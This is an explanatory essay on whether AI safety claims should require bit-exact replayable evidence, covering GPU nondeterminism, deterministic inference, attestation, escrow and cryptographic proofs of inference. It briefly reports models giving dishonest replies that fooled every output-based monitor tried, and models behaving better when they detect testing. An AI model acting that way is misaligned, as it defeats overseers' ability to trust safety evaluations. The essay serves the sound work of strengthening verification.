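# Should AI safety claims rest only on evidence that others can rerun exactly?

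## What would it mean for safety evidence to be replayable?

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. Governments, customers and the companies themselves rely on these claims when deciding whether to restrict, buy or release a model. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which testers run the model on a set of requests, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Outsiders can seldom repeat these experiments, and two runs of the same test often give slightly different results. One possible response is to count evidence only if someone outside the company can rerun it and get exactly the same output. Whether that is a good rule depends a lot on what "rerun" means, and people who write about AI testing use the word for quite different checks.

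### How a refusal rate comes about

A typical safety claim is that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests. To measure this, a tester might collect 400 prompts and send each one to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Above zero, a program makes pseudo-random draws, and a single number called the seed fixes their sequence.

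The test software stores each exchange as a transcript, and a scorer marks whether it is a refusal. The scorer may be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or an LLM judge, which is another language model that classifies the answers. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) describes LLM judges as standard in test software, including safety tests whose pass/fail verdict may decide whether a model ships. If the scorer marks 376 of the 400 transcripts as refusals, the average is 94%.

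Let *x* be a prompt, *M* the model snapshot, *T* the temperature, *r* the seed and *e* the hardware and software it runs on. The transcript is *y* = *M*(*x*, *T*, *r*, *e*). The published figure is the average of *s*(*y*) over all prompts, where the scorer *s* returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Testers usually control *x* and *T* but often have little control over *e*, which is one reason outputs can vary even at temperature zero.

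A tester who wants others to be able to follow these steps has to keep detailed records. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The guide is about capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but a refusal test involves the same steps.

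Published claims come with much less. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use the 94% claim as an example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. To evaluate it, a reader needs the prompts, the judging procedure, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the model version. They find that developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions to raters.

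### Four ways to rerun a test

**Authenticating the record** means confirming that the stored transcripts and score are the ones the test produced. The checker does not need to run the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the data into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about what ran inside it. They publish the signed result in a public registry. A prototype ran common audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1.

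A signature does not guarantee that a record is true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, presents a tool for sealing the records of AI agents (models that act through other software) and concedes that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record, which no later check will catch. Even a genuine record can be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) documents agent software that accepts only one action at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the software rejects the reply, asks for a single action, and saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection, so an auditor who reads it cannot tell that anything is missing.

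**Rescoring** applies the scorer again to the existing transcripts. It catches arithmetic errors and lets a critic try a different scorer on the same answers, which is probably the easiest useful thing an outsider can do. If the scorer is a fixed rule, the verdicts should match exactly. If it is an LLM judge, it has its own snapshot, temperature and seed, so rerunning it raises the same difficulties as rerunning the tested model. Agents add a further complication because their transcripts include responses from outside tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's replay tool can feed stored model responses back into an agent's software, and it did so in ten scenarios without any live model calls. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because it did not also substitute stored tool responses.

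In **exact replay**, the checker reruns the computation from the start, using the recorded *x*, *M*, *T*, *r* and *e*, and compares the output with the original bit for bit. The replay fails if even one character differs. The checker needs access to the snapshot, directly or through someone trustworthy, and a record that includes everything important. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) includes an automatic test of the record. For each decision by an agent, the test returns "possible", "degraded" or "impossible" and lists what is missing. It is meant for replays in which the tester changes one condition, such as how much a monitor could see, but an incomplete record would prevent exact replay too.

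**Statistical reproduction** repeats the test with fresh randomness. The transcripts will differ, so the checker looks only at whether the new score falls within a stated margin of the old one. Suppose the second run yields 371 refusals out of 400, or 92.75%. With 400 prompts, random variation in the model's answers gives the score a standard deviation of up to about 1.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 1.25 points, although the same run would fail an exact replay.

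A tester can go further and check the claim with different prompts, tools or people, which is independent replication. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reasonably complains that "replay" has come to mean too many things. Some systems present recorded inputs to a live model, whose answers may change, while others rebuild the original run from a sealed record. A developer could also honestly call evidence "replayable" and mean only that nobody has edited the file.

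### Reproducible, replicable, valid

Scientists in general have not settled this vocabulary either. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Repeatability, a term the report takes from metrology, the science of measurement, is how close measurements come to one another when the same operator takes them with the same equipment, under constant conditions and close together in time.

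Other fields use these words differently, and some reverse their meanings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results hold up, used to call results "replicated" if a second team obtained them with the original authors' materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match the rest of science.

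Tests of language models fit these definitions awkwardly. A second run with a new seed is an attempt at reproduction if the prompts are the data, but an attempt at replication if the transcripts are. Exact replay is clearly reproducibility, in its strictest form. The National Academies committee expected "full bitwise reproduction" in many cases where a second researcher has the data, the code and an adequate description of the methods. For some research questions, it allowed results to vary within an accepted range. It also listed artificial intelligence among the areas where the limits of reproducibility were still being studied.

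The committee also warned that an exact match does not make a computation correct, because an unnoticed bug will produce the same wrong answer every time. Whether a test measures what the claim is about is a separate property, called validity. NAAIMES divides validity into construct validity (whether the test measures the intended concept) and external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions). It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes external validity and reproducibility separate requirements.

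The 94% figure could replay perfectly and still fail on both counts. The model may have picked up cues that it was being tested and behaved better than it does with customers. The scorer may also have misread the answers, and a replay would repeat its mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models gave dishonest replies that fooled every output-based monitor the experimenters tried.

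### The strict rule

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence, which is whether a court may consider it at all, from its weight, which is how much it counts once admitted. A rule about rerunning evidence could govern either. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a system in which AI agents check whether a piece of work meets its requirements, has an admissibility rule. Each check yields an outcome, a basis (the stored record or the outside world) and a witness that others can replay. When a requirement concerns the outside world, evidence from the record alone can neither satisfy nor refute it, so the system marks the check as failed instead of giving it partial credit.

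The strict rule about AI safety is an admissibility rule in the same sense. **Evidence may support a safety claim only if a third party can rerun the recorded computation that produced it and get the same output bit for bit.** The rule excludes all other evidence, however careful the work behind it. It doesn't set how much weight the admitted evidence deserves, and that evidence may still be invalid.

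To have any force, the rule must require that both the transcripts and the scoring can be replayed from the model snapshot. If the computation could start from stored transcripts, a developer could comply by publishing a file of them and a short script that averages the scores. That would be rescoring, and it wouldn't show whether the model ever wrote those answers.

### The case for it

The main benefit is that readers would no longer have to take the developer's word. Someone who reads the 94% figure now has to trust that the company tested the snapshot it named, used the prompts it described and reported the actual results. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are the hardest to check. Their example is Anthropic's April 2026 release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and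 independent evaluations. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure at the time, yet outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues for requiring identical bits, even though a close match would satisfy most scientists, because a dishonest developer can use the tolerance to hide secret messages in the output, altered software, or extra computation run alongside the declared work. These concerns are mostly about policing data centres. For a refusal rate the concern is narrower, mainly that the company ran something other than the model it sells, and exact replay would address that too.

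Supporters can also say that the rule helps expose selective reporting, though replaying the published run won't reveal it. Suppose a developer runs the test with ten different seeds and publishes the best score. If chance moves the score by 1.2 points from run to run, the best of ten will on average be about 1.8 points above the true rate, so a true rate of 94% would be reported as nearly 96%. The published run would still replay exactly. The rule helps because it gives outsiders a working copy of the test, and trying a few other seeds would soon show that the published one was lucky. It would be better still if the developer couldn't choose the seed. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking that a contractor trained a model as agreed, used a public source of random numbers to pick which parts of a run the auditor would replay. In one trial, two of the three parts it picked matched bit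 for bit, and the audit caught a mismatch planted in the third. A safety test could pick its seeds in the same way.

Exact replay can also help settle disputes. Suppose one laboratory reports 94% and another, testing what it believes is the same model, gets 88%. The cause might be different prompt formatting, a compressed version of the weights, a different judge or an unannounced update. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that researchers spend considerable effort recreating the exact set-ups of earlier papers, because test settings are not standard and authors often do not report them clearly. Attempts at replication seldom end such arguments, and the National Academies observe that the outcome may be only a degree of agreement rather than a pass or fail. Exact replay gives a yes or a no, and false alarms need not be a problem. *ReplayAudit* reports none in 15,000 clean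 traces.

Last, a test that replays exactly is much easier to debug. An investigator can change one setting, rerun the test, and know that any difference in the output comes from that setting. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout started a movement for "reproducible research" in the 1990s for a similar reason. According to the National Academies, minor mistakes in code were leading to serious errors in published results, and Claerbout wanted data and code made public so that others could recompute the results.

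### Who comes near to it

Several recent proposals include part of the rule. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, puts it most bluntly. It compares pairs of replayed runs and says that if deterministic replay fails, every empirical claim based on those comparisons is invalid. However, this applies to one experimental design, and the paper left a full bit-for-bit test of its own system to a later version.

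*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes that a verifier reproduce each line of evidence inside protected hardware while the weights stay sealed. Its authors think this is feasible for simpler analyses of the internals of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but call the harder analyses of models above 405 billion "aspirational". Reproducing evidence is also a less strict requirement than matching it bit for bit.

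In August 2026, a contributor to an online forum proposed that developers attach a digital fingerprint to every model snapshot they deploy and let the public replay their safety tests. Outsiders could then confirm that the model in the published safety report is the one the public is using.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make the closest scholarly case for rerunnable safety claims, but they ask for confidence intervals, while the strict rule requires bit-for-bit identical results. Their proposal mostly limits how much weight a claim can be given. They would let a paper keep a claim whose evidence nobody can review, even confidentially, as long as the claim serves as context and does not justify a release.

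No named author seems to have defended the strict rule for every kind of safety evidence. It is best treated as a limiting case, because each milder proposal relaxes some part of it, and it is hard to judge how far to relax a rule without knowing what evidence the strict version would exclude.

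## Why do identical runs give different outputs, and can this be fixed?

Two runs of the same test on the same snapshot can differ because of the random draws above temperature zero. Even at temperature zero, they can differ because the computer rounds the same sum differently from one run to the next. To replay a run exactly, a tester has to control both, and the random draws are easier to control.

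### Sampling with a seed

Recording the seed may not be enough to repeat the random draws. Servers process many requests together, and the usual sampling function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, can give a request different draws depending on the other requests in the group. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement sampling function for use in SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models. The new function uses the request's own seed to compute a random number for every candidate token, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. Because the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it.

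*Deterministic Inference*, the manual page for the program SGLang, goes slightly too far in saying that the same seed now always gives the same response. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's seeded outputs still changed in all 20 test cases where a neighbouring request used temperature zero or an extra sampling rule. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling, so a tester can avoid the problem by using the same settings for the whole test.

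A seed fixes the random draws used to select tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. If rounding moves a token's probability from 49.9% to 50.1% between runs, the same draw can select a different token. A seed therefore guarantees identical outputs only if the arithmetic is also identical.

### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest value after every addition. Let *a* = 1230, *b* = 4 and *c* = 4.

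- (*a* + *b*) + *c*: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, which rounds to **1230**.
- *a* + (*b* + *c*): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to **1240**.

The correct answer is 1238. In the first order, each 4 is added separately and is lost to rounding. In the second, the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total.

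Real computers keep more digits but do far more additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications and as many additions for each token. GPUs, the chips that run most of these models, usually add in a 32-bit format and then round the result to a 16-bit format called BF16 before storing it. BF16 keeps between two and three decimal digits, so the example above isn't much of an exaggeration.

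The differences between identical runs are not random. A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same total, so the question is why the order changes.

### From a busy server to a different text

A GPU can give identical results on every run even though its many cores work in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Parallel cores are a common explanation for differing outputs because some GPU software uses atomic additions, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on which cores finish first. The standard code for running a language model hardly ever needs atomic additions.

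Identical runs give different outputs because other people's traffic changes the size of the batch in which a request is processed. A server processes waiting requests together in batches because this is much faster than taking them one by one, so the batch size rises and falls with the server's load.

For each mathematical operation, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, and the best way to divide the work among the GPU's cores depends on the batch size. A large batch has enough requests to keep every core busy, so a single core can add up a whole sum from beginning to end. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel divides a long sum among them. It might split 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up each group, and combine the five subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so the total may differ in its last digits.

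The rounding can also depend on whether the server has cached part of an earlier conversation. Xin and colleagues point out that if a server processes 100 tokens of a prompt and then generates 50 more, it groups the sums differently than if it had processed all 150 at once.

These differences rarely matter to someone reading the output. The model gives each candidate token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by *d*, the higher-scoring token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If rounding raises *d* by 0.05, a token at 50% rises to about 51.2%, but a token at 99% rises only to 99.05%.

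In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other requests, using four models on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Almost all the large changes were among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and the results were similar for every model and chip.

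At temperature zero, rounding can change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and wrote "know". In another run, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have".

After that the two texts diverge, because the model reads its own output before choosing each new token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with normal batching, with 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. But after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no further matching stretches.

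In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

### How far scores move

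A model's text can change between runs while its score stays nearly the same. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems, or 60%, so an exact replay would have failed on those. The final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

The variation can be much larger. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, also at temperature zero, under 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The most unstable was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, which means its best and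 worst scores were at least 17 points apart. The length of its answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviations were below 2 points for accuracy and at most about 210 tokens for length.

The results are compatible. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and a chain of thought with thousands of tokens passes through many near-ties. The same reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. A refusal test with hundreds of prompts and short answers should be fairly stable too. A test that follows an AI agent through a couple of dozen long tasks is probably more like the AIME.

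Yuan and colleagues suggest doing all the arithmetic in a 32-bit format, FP32. This almost eliminated the spread in AIME accuracy, but the texts still didn't always match. On the hardest set of programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's still differed somewhere across the 12 configurations. FP32 also doubles the memory and time that a model needs. Their variant, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use, which cuts the memory by about a third compared with full FP32. More digits make rounding less likely to change a token, which makes scores more stable, but exact replay requires that no token change at all.

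### Making the order independent of the load

The direct solution is to do every sum in the same order each time. A system is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result however many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the kernels for the three kinds of operation that involve long sums.

Normalisation, which rescales the model's internal values, was the simplest to fix, because one core can handle each request's sum from start to finish. For matrix multiplication, they used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens, was harder. Its sums grow with the length of the text, and a kernel that never split them would be very slow. Kernels normally split a sum into as many equal pieces as needed,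 so 1,000 items might become four pieces of 250. They kept the size of the pieces constant instead, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries then stay in the same places regardless of what else the server is doing.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 short answers on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

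### Recording the batch size

Another approach is to keep the fast kernels and record what they did. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested whether ordinary software already gives repeatable results when the set-up stays the same. Cankaya ran two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without special settings on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' token probabilities and, in some cases, their internal values. This is a stricter test than comparing text, because these numbers can differ between runs even when the text is identical.

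Cankaya got results that were identical to the last bit when the type of GPU, the weights, the way the GPUs shared the model, the software versions and the batch size were all fixed. In one set of trials, seven GPU products each ran the same prompt ten times, and each product gave identical results every time. Two separate cards of the same type also matched. H100 and H200 chips, which share a core design, matched each other, but most other pairs of GPU types did not. Updating NVIDIA's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, while going from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU that Cankaya tested. The number of neighbouring requests affected the results, but their content never did.

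The one exception involved models that store their weights as small integers to save memory. Certain kernels that convert these weights back use atomic additions. An 8-billion-parameter model in one of these formats gave identical results across runs with one kernel, but its results varied when Cankaya switched that kernel off and the software fell back on an older one. Cankaya traced the variation in the only other irregular model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to the same kind of conversion. Testers can probably avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel or format, but they have to know about it first.

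A checker who follows this method needs a record of:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the operator used
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for writing answers
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step, or else the complete batches.

If the server processes new prompts and generates answers in the same step, the record must also include each request's stage and length. The list covers only the arithmetic, so a tester must also record the exact prompt, temperature, seed and sampling function. Most of this stays constant throughout a test. The batch size changes, but logging it takes only one whole number per step.

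Cankaya also showed that the checker doesn't always need the same GPU. An emulator running entirely on ordinary processors imitated each rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. Some operations, such as exponentials, use approximations built into the chip, so Cankaya measured the chip's output for every possible input and stored the results in tables, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes. For one type of block in a 4-billion-parameter model, the emulator reproduced every intermediate value from four types of GPU. It also reproduced an A100's complete pass through all 36 layers.

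Most of those perfect matches were with an open library of kernels. Cankaya could find no pattern in how NVIDIA's own library, which most software uses, selects kernels, so the emulator needs a catalogue of which kernel the library uses for each matrix size. With the catalogue, it matched on almost every test. The exception was an H100 with a 100-token prompt, where the library used a proprietary kernel and 38% of the values in one operation were wrong, typically by the smallest possible amount.

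All of this evidence comes from NVIDIA hardware, and the emulator has handled only a small, dense model. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through just a few of their many sub-networks. Cankaya found that several of these give identical outputs when rerun on real GPUs, and expects the emulator to extend to them because they use no new kinds of arithmetic. The experiments don't cover training, which uses atomic additions more often, but LMSYS reports two training runs with identical curves under deterministic settings. Most safety tests only run a finished model, so this limit matters mainly when a tester retrains the model first.

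### What repeatability costs now

Support for deterministic output has spread quickly. SGLang has a deterministic mode that users turn on with one flag, and vLLM has an equivalent setting. In an earlier release of vLLM, the feature required recent NVIDIA chips. The *Batch Invariance* page of vLLM's manual now lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and successful tests on models as large as DeepSeek-V3, though it still labels the feature as beta. There is also now a version of vLLM for some Huawei chips.

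Both modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation, and engineers have found several ways to avoid this. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed and then check them in fixed-size groups, using a pass that always adds in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. Requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check. *BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) keep the batch dimensions constant so that the fast kernels always behave the same way. *CoRun* does this by padding the batch. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast kernels and hold constant only the few values through which the batch size affects which kernel runs.

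| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with normal running |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, late 2025 version | Gond and colleagues | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token |
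| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token |
| Checking and going back, for 2% of requests | Gond and colleagues | 3% longer median wait |
| Constant batch dimensions | *BlockLock* | 5.4–6.9% longer |
| Fixed choice of kernels | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |

The rows come from different models, machines and workloads, so they don't show that the built-in modes have become slower. The highest ratios are from overloaded servers, where a small loss of speed makes the queue grow without limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes the overhead of the model's batch-invariant kernels as minimal. The developers wrote one attention kernel for busy periods and another for quiet ones, and designed both to add numbers in the same order.

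Even a 10% increase in cost is a lot of money for a company with millions of customers, but it's a minor expense for a tester. A few hundred prompts take minutes on a single GPU with a small model, so even doubling that time matters little. The tester should run the job on a separate server, because a deterministic request can slow the others it runs with. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, the speed for all eleven was 56% lower than when none of them was deterministic.

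Deterministic mode changes the rounding, so a model run in it is not exactly the model that customers use. But on the 1,319 mathematics problems, Xin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.6% in SGLang's deterministic mode, against 93.7–94.0% in normal mode. A safety score probably wouldn't change much either, unless it depended on a small number of very long answers.

### What is still hard

Anyone who has a language model's weights and runs the server can now make its output exactly replayable. They can turn on a deterministic mode, which is slower, or keep the fast kernels and log the batch sizes. Running on GPUs therefore doesn't prevent a developer from replaying its refusal test.

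Replay on a different set-up is much harder. Xin and colleagues promise identical outputs only for one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values. If the checker has four GPUs and the developer used eight, the sums split differently, and matching the outputs requires another set of special kernels. Someone who wants to replay a 2026 test in 2031 will need more than the published weights and seed. They will also need the old software and the same generation of chip or a good emulator of it.

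Some memory-saving methods cause a further problem. With certain 8-bit formats, Xin and colleagues note, the software sets a common scale for the numbers based on every request in the batch. One request's content can then affect the rounding of another's, so recording the batch size alone is no longer enough. The tester can save all the requests on a dedicated test server, where the others are just more test prompts, but not on a public service, where they are other customers' messages.

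Testers who can reach a model only through a company's public service are the least able to repeat a run exactly. They can choose the prompt and perhaps the temperature, but they can't see the batch size, GPU type or software version, or switch on a deterministic mode unless the company offers one. The company would have to supply a record of these details, and someone outside the company would need a way to check it without being given the weights.

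## How can an outsider check a run of a secret model?

To replay a run exactly, a checker needs the weights, the right snapshot and a record of the software and hardware that served it. Leading developers usually keep all of these private, partly because anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the material released with them.

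Developers also retire old snapshots. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro snapshot. Ayyagari works at Google and was using its cloud platform, but the platform withdrew the older snapshot during the study. The study still compared two snapshots of Claude Sonnet. Anyone who had relied on a safety test of the withdrawn Gemini model probably could not rerun it.

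The public replay proposal of August 2026 addresses these problems by having the developer publish a digital fingerprint of each snapshot it deploys, record the safety test inside protected hardware, and put the model in escrow for later release. Until the release, cryptographic proofs can substitute for a replay. A developer can also let a trusted auditor rerun the test, which needs less new technology than the other methods.

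### A fingerprint for each snapshot

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. A developer can publish the hash of its weights without revealing them. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones it hashed.

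Many software publishers support reproducible builds by releasing their source code with a hash of the finished program. Anyone who compiles the code in the same way should get a file with the same hash. This doesn't work for a secret model, because outsiders have nothing to compile. Until someone else sees the weights, a developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another.

A customer can learn very little about what is running from a model's name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without changing the name, such as compressing the weights, cutting off earlier parts of a conversation, or using a cheaper system prompt (the hidden instructions that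 come before the user's message). A new system prompt can change how often a model refuses without changing the original weights file. The commitment behind a safety claim should therefore include the number format, the system prompt and the sampling rule.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for agreements between rival governments. It would have developers commit every version of a model saved during training, and the software they run around the model, to at least one independent body.

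### Recording the test in protected hardware

Protected hardware, as in the *Attestable Audits* scheme, can show that the committed model is the one that ran. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes this check in services that promise to keep prompts private. An auditor compares the hardware's signed certificate with published fingerprints of the source code. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check months later what ran on a given day. For a safety test, the certificate would also have to cover the hash of the weights.

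This method depends on trustworthy hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a May meeting about verifying AI development, notes that the checker must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer to handle their secret keys properly. It adds that the technology gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem when the company being checked keeps the machine in its own building. Current versions are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Speed is less of a problem. Song cites measurements on an NVIDIA H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

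A signed record would not satisfy the strict rule, because nobody outside the company can rerun anything. It only authenticates the transcripts.

### Escrow and later release

Under the third step of the August proposal, the developer deposits the model with someone else and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it. One suggestion is to release it once public models are ahead of it on every risk that developers track, because its release would then add little danger. After the release, anyone could hash the file, compare the result with the hash from launch day, and replay the original test.

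Escrow solves the problem of retired snapshots and would eventually let the public replay the run exactly. The deposit would have to include the serving software and a full record of the run. Whoever holds the deposit would also need very good security.

The main drawback is that the replay might come years later, while a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs evidence now. The prospect of being caught gives a developer some reason to be honest, but less reason if the model will be obsolete and the executives gone by the time anyone can check.

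### Proofs that keep the weights hidden

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement is that the committed model produces a certain reply to a certain prompt. The developer writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations and generates a file that no one could feasibly produce unless all the equations hold. The checker can verify this file on an ordinary processor without the weights.

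Until recently, proving a run was far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate, based on that figure, that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once.

In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic collaborators released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights,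 once per model. After that, a single H100 processes about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. FlashProve needs about 0.009 seconds per token, compared with about 0.02 to 0.9 for the published systems covered in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

Generating a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That rules out proofs for most everyday traffic, but a safety test is small enough to make them practical. If each of the 400 exchanges in a refusal test fits into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could produce all the proofs in about an hour, and a checker could verify them in about two hours.

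*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model would have picked it. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Cutting replies short could inflate a refusal rate, because a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful answer looks like a refusal if the record stops after the first sentence.

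Sable's proofs cover every token, the point where the reply stops, and sampling from a fixed seed. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. For now, the system is therefore meant for open models, where an outsider with enough GPUs could rerun the test instead.

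Both systems also prove a run of a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. A proof needs exact equations, so they first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg compared the converted 32-billion-parameter model with the original on ordinary text and found that they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A converted model's refusal rate might stay just as close to the original's, but nobody should assume that it does. The developer would have to run the safety test on the converted model, then either serve that version to customers or show that the two behave alike.

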